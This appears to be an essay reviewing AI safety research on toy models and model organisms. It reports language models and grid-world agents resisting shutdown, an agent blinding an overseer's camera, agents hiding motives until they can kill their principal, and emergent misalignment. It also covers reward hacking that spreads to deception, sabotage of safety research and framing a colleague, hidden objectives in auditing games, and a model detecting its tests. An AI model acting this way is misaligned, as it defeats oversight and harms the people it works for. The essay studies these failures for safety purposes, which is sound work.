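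That resembles the game, in which a robot has less reason to defer to a less reliable signal. But in the developer sessions, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. A model that has learned to follow instructions would also usually stop, without estimating what anybody wants. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer design obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. For the game's result to transfer, the models would have to comply for the same reason as the robot, and the low rates don't show that they do. A closer test would keep the request fixed and vary how sure the model is of the user's wishes and how competent the user seems.

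Evidence that models resist shutdown is just as hard to interpret. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Partway through a list of maths problems, they warned models that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable of the thirteen models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining that the way to comply was to keep asking for problems. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the original result.

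A developer could instead build the game's mechanism into an assistant on purpose. *AssistanceZero* (2025) takes a step toward this by presenting a method for solving games of this kind in an environment with about 10^400 possible human goals.

### Three uses of a toy model

The off-switch game is a model used to derive the conditions under which a robot defers to a human. The result is mathematical, so it holds whether or not any such robot exists. Using it to predict or design a real system, however, requires the result to carry over to that system. Neth describes this difficulty as a dilemma, because strong assumptions lead to interesting guarantees but may not fit real AI systems, while weak assumptions fit more systems but prove little.

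A toy model can also refute a general claim, even if its results don't carry over to real systems. Carey and Garber and colleagues each give a counterexample to the claim that uncertainty about human values always makes a robot accept shutdown, and either one is enough to refute it, however artificial the example. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano bases a research method on this kind of refutation. He looks for a way of training AI that prevents it from deliberately deceiving people and resisting correction, whatever neural networks turn out to learn. An algorithm meant to work in every case must work in simple ones, so a failure in a toy case is enough to reject it.

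A toy case still has to be possible. Christiano once tested a proposal against an AI that models the world atom by atom, in terms no human could connect to anything people care about. The case turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. Christiano repaired it by letting the AI reason partly in coarser terms that are still foreign to humans. Some object that real networks learn nothing so tidy. Christiano replies that no proposal so far relies on messiness to work, but accepts that a method could pass the simple cases and fail in a complicated one, so success in a toy case proves much less than failure. And a developer who claims only that a method works on next year's models can reasonably ask whether the toy failure would occur in them.

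Finally, a toy model can show that something is possible. Stuart Armstrong imagined a grid world in which an agent collects crystals for a shopkeeper, who pays it in hearts and can kill it at any time. The agent could get all the hearts it wants by shooting the shopkeeper with a bow, so it has reason to behave well only until it can do that safely. Armstrong argued on paper, from seven assumptions, that selection would favour agents that hide their motives until then. He also warned that the small world makes control look too easy, because the shopkeeper can ban the bow from the shop, whereas in a richer world no single object would reveal the danger.

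*AI Risk Demos*, on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes a runnable version of a different Armstrong toy world. An agent earns rewards by pushing blocks into a hole, and a camera ends the run after the first block. After perhaps 100,000 trials, a simple learning program learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push in several others. The program does not plan or model its world, so the demonstration refutes the idea that an AI needs bad intentions, or any intentions, to get around its overseers. This holds even if the result does not transfer to other systems.

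Predicting that a more capable system would do the same requires more than the grid world, which on its own offers only a how-possibly explanation. A critic could say that somebody would notice the misbehaviour long before the hundred-thousandth trial. In response, the page proposes a tree-search version of the demonstration, to show that an AI able to plan could find the trick by searching through a model of its world, without ever having tried it.

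## Model organisms: language models trained to misbehave

Armstrong's toy worlds show failures in programs that have almost no other behavior. Researchers can also produce failures in language models, which are much closer to the systems they worry about. They train a working model to misbehave in a chosen way and study the result, which they call a model organism.

Evan Hubinger, Nicholas Schiefer, Carson Denison and Ethan Perez argued in 2023 for deliberately training language models to misbehave. There was then hardly any evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as an AI that behaves well during training and pursues a different goal afterwards. Such a failure requires several abilities and tendencies at once, so they proposed producing each one separately and then combining them. Researchers could then learn what causes the failure and test remedies on a model known to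 have it. Convincing examples might also persuade companies and governments to accept costly precautions.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggested judging how far off a failure is by how much artificial help the experimenter has to give before it appears. If the failure needs a lot of help, the organism shows only that it is possible. If it appears in realistic training despite developers' efforts to prevent it, that is evidence about how likely it is. An early critic thought that experiments with any artificial help reveal little about what a model would do without it.

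The name comes from biology, where a model organism is usually a species such as the lab mouse. Biologists study properties the mouse already has, and they have reason to expect results to transfer to humans because the two species share an ancestor and develop in similar ways. A disease model is a strain that researchers have bred or altered to develop a disease such as Alzheimer's or liver cancer. Its symptoms can match those of the human disease even when the causes differ. Mouse cancers, for example, typically occur in young, healthy animals, while human cancers often occur in old people. Most model organisms in AI safety are disease models in this sense. But AI researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can rerun something like the training process they suspect of causing a problem.

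### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, to write code with security holes without mentioning them. The model also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not have the same effect.

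The size of the effect depends on the questions. As Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

GPT-4o is also large and closed, so outsiders can't examine its activations. In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues built model organisms that were easier to study. Instead of insecure code, they used training data containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. The earlier open organism, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, and 67% of its answers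 were coherent. The new data caused misalignment even in a model with half a billion parameters.

A critic objected that the new training data was also more similar to the test. Betley's model was trained to write code and then answered open-ended questions in English, whereas the new models were trained to give bad advice on one topic and then gave bad advice on others. The critic took the two studies together to show that misalignment spreads strongly within a domain and only weakly across domains. Turner and Soligo's side replied that advising someone to murder her husband is still very different from recommending the wrong vitamin.

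Later experiments mostly support the critic. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept the content of the training data but changed its form, for example by rewriting medical advice as functions in a computer program. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's activations. The closer the question was, the more harmful the trained model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

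Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models on insecure code and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The smallest models showed almost none. Training on bad medical advice affected all twelve. The original result holds up in large models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. But a half-billion-parameter model trained on bad advice is probably a poor guide to GPT-4o trained on insecure code.

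The mechanisms may differ too. Soligo and colleagues found that different kinds of bad advice shifted a model's activations in nearly the same direction, which suggested a common cause. Li and colleagues extended the comparison to insecure code. In one Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found with insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. A fix developed on one organism could therefore make another worse, even though both seem to have the same problem.

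### Misalignment from reward hacking

Few developers would train a model on bad medical advice, but many use reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for completing tasks. Sometimes, in ordinary training, the model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, it may write a program that passes its tests without solving the problem.

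In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences of reward hacking, using coding tasks from the company's own model training. Once a model had learned to cheat on these tasks, it also pretended to share its trainers' goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to sabotage safety research. The experiment was still partly artificial, because the researchers told the model about the cheats, either in its instructions or in synthetic documents. But text about reward hacking could easily get into training data by accident, so this method departs much less from normal practice than training a model on insecure code does.

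Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so other groups have tried to reproduce the result with open ones. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports an attempt at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but the misalignment was patchy. One model framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions only 2.5% of the time. In another attempt, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models learned to cheat but did not become egregiously misaligned.

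Other studies found a clearer effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that a model in the o3-mini family became more deceptive about its use of tools as it learned to hack tests. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. When they added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated but ended up about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic had found the same. Which other behaviors a model picks up when it learns to cheat seems to depend partly on what it associates with cheating.

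Jose and Stastny then tried to plant that association in advance, with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief when asked and defended it when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. This is a problem for the common method of building model organisms by planting beliefs in them, because a belief can pass many tests in conversation and still fail to affect later training in the way those tests suggest.

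### The auditing game

Model organisms can also be used to test interpretability tools. Because the builders know what behaviour they planted, they can check whether a tool finds it, much as Sharkey, Braun and Millidge checked their autoencoder against planted features. For this use, the behaviour need not be dangerous or even likely.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a game in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. It had learned from synthetic documents that reward models favour oddities such as chocolate in recipes, and it included them in its answers. Three of the four teams discovered the objective. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped.

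In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a copy of the organism from Llama 3.3 70B. They found an autoencoder feature that became active when the copy exploited one of the supposed flaws. Two ways of questioning the model had sometimes revealed the original's objective, but they revealed almost nothing in the copy. So a method that works on one organism can fail on a deliberate copy of it.

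One reason to distrust such tests is narrow fine-tuning, which uses data concentrated on one behaviour. Alex Cloud and Stewy Slocum argued in 2025 that it has side effects ordinary training might not have. Narrow data leave the model's behaviour on everything else unconstrained, so it can develop oddities there, and emergent misalignment may be partly an example of this. The planted material can also become too prominent. When Slocum planted false facts in models, colleagues could read the facts in the models' activations before anyone had asked a relevant question. A tool that finds a behaviour planted this way may be detecting the effects of the training method. However, some companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data, and the experiments are realistic for those models.

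*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this problem in 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. An AI investigator found the behaviours more easily in models trained on documents about them than in models trained on demonstrations of them. In one comparison, tools that use a model's internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first group but made almost no difference on the second. However, the behaviours differed in strength from model to model, and stronger behaviours are easier to find with any tool.

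### One quirk, seven ways to train it

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed most of that difference. They built 61 organisms from two open models with about a billion parameters each. Every organism had one of three harmless quirks: treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes when the subject was food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts.

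They used seven training methods. Six were forms of narrow fine-tuning. These used sample conversations, documents that conveyed the quirk indirectly, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, "integrated" method repeated a stage of the original model's training with the quirk worked into the data. It is the closest of the seven to how a quirk might arise by accident in a company's own training. They adjusted the amount and speed of training until all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the integrated version.

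Szablewski and colleagues then tried four tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Activation steering exaggerates the difference between the organism's activations and the original model's, to see how this changes what the organism writes.
- The logit lens translates activations from inside the network into words.
- The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that works better in early layers.

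Whether a tool worked depended heavily on the training method. This was clearest in the figures for the activation oracle, which also cover "students", models that acquired a quirk by training on the answers of a teacher organism.

| How the organism acquired its quirk | Accuracy of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated method only | 10.8% |
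| From a teacher's answers, average | 16.3% |
| From a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| From a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| From a teacher trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The integrated organisms were usually among the hardest to read. The ranking of the other methods depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which many researchers expected to make a quirk harder to find, clearly reduced the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, increased it in two and made little difference in four. Even using a new set of training examples for the submarine quirk changed how easy it was to detect. These differences seem unlikely to be due to chance, because retraining the cake organisms with the data in a different order usually changed little.

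Szablewski and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces of the unnatural style of its data. A student model trained on its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers would not pick up those traces. They also found that the tools worked best when they could compare an organism with the model it came from. Auditors of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, often have no earlier version without the suspected behaviour.

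The organisms were tiny by current standards and their quirks were harmless, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. The variation between training methods is harder to dismiss. If the method can make this much difference to the same quirk at the same strength, a tool's success on one organism is weak evidence that it will work on a model whose behaviour nobody deliberately trained.

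Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested that more directly. They collected odd behaviours that had arisen in language models without anyone planting them. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30. An AI investigator had to predict whether such a change would alter the behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language had all helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the investigator's predictions. They still didn't help after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimising how the investigator used them.

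The origin of the behaviour had changed, but so had the task, from discovering a hidden objective to predicting the effect of an edit. Researchers could interpolate by giving the investigator the same prediction task on planted behaviours and seeing whether the tools became useful again.

### How realistic an organism has to be

Training can also damage organisms in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports that many published organisms follow instructions less well than the models they came from and have less consistent preferences. Some repeat their training material unprompted. AuditBench's training documents describe a fictional AI called PRISM-4, from a company called Nexus. In one group of AuditBench's Qwen organisms, 15.2% of answers mentioned one of these names, often in reply to unrelated questions. When asked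 what had inspired an author to write a book, one organism cited PRISM-4's habit of giving praise.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A model trained to be poetic or humorous should be worse at following precise instructions. One of AuditBench's developers also replied that its main results came from Llama models, not the Qwen ones. But the leaks are a serious problem for auditing tests, since a model that was really hiding something would be unlikely to reveal it unprompted.

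How realistic a model organism needs to be depends on its purpose. In *Three types of model organism*, Francis Rhys Ward describes "worst-case" organisms, which researchers use to stress-test safety techniques. These can behave unnaturally as long as the problem they pose is harder than the real one. Ward gives AuditBench as an example, but its organisms leak their training data, so they are hardly a worst case. "Natural" organisms come from a small change to a realistic training process, as in MacDiarmid's experiment, so their training has to be realistic. "Constructed" organisms are trained directly to have the feared property. Researchers hope to learn from them how a real system with that property would behave, so the behaviour has to be realistic even if the training isn't. Ward suggests building such organisms in several independent ways and trusting the results that hold across them.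 Szablewski and colleagues in effect ran this check on interpretability tools, and the results differed between organisms.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that toy models, constructed model organisms and tiny language models such as the smallest GPT-2 are so far from frontier models that researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. The team did not rule out such work, but wanted a stronger case for it, with a clear link to a safety goal and a task that measures progress.

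One reply was that today's frontier models are also poor stand-ins for the systems people worry about. Future systems may be much more aware of their situation and more expensive to evaluate, and they may be working against their developers. A method for getting a model to reveal what it knows might work now only because current models don't recognise it. Researchers could test this by building a model organism that recognises the method, and the result might be more informative about future systems than any experiment on an ordinary current model.

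The two sides were fairly close. The DeepMind side accepted organisms built to test one specific prediction about future models, and its critic agreed that open-ended exploration is better done on real models. This division seems reasonable, because someone testing a specific prediction knows which features of the organism have to be realistic, while someone exploring freely can't know which findings are artefacts.

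They still disagreed about which should get more attention. The DeepMind side preferred to use a real model whenever one already had a version of the future problem. Their example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that could often detect when it was being tested. Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misbehaviour in it, but when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being in a test, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.
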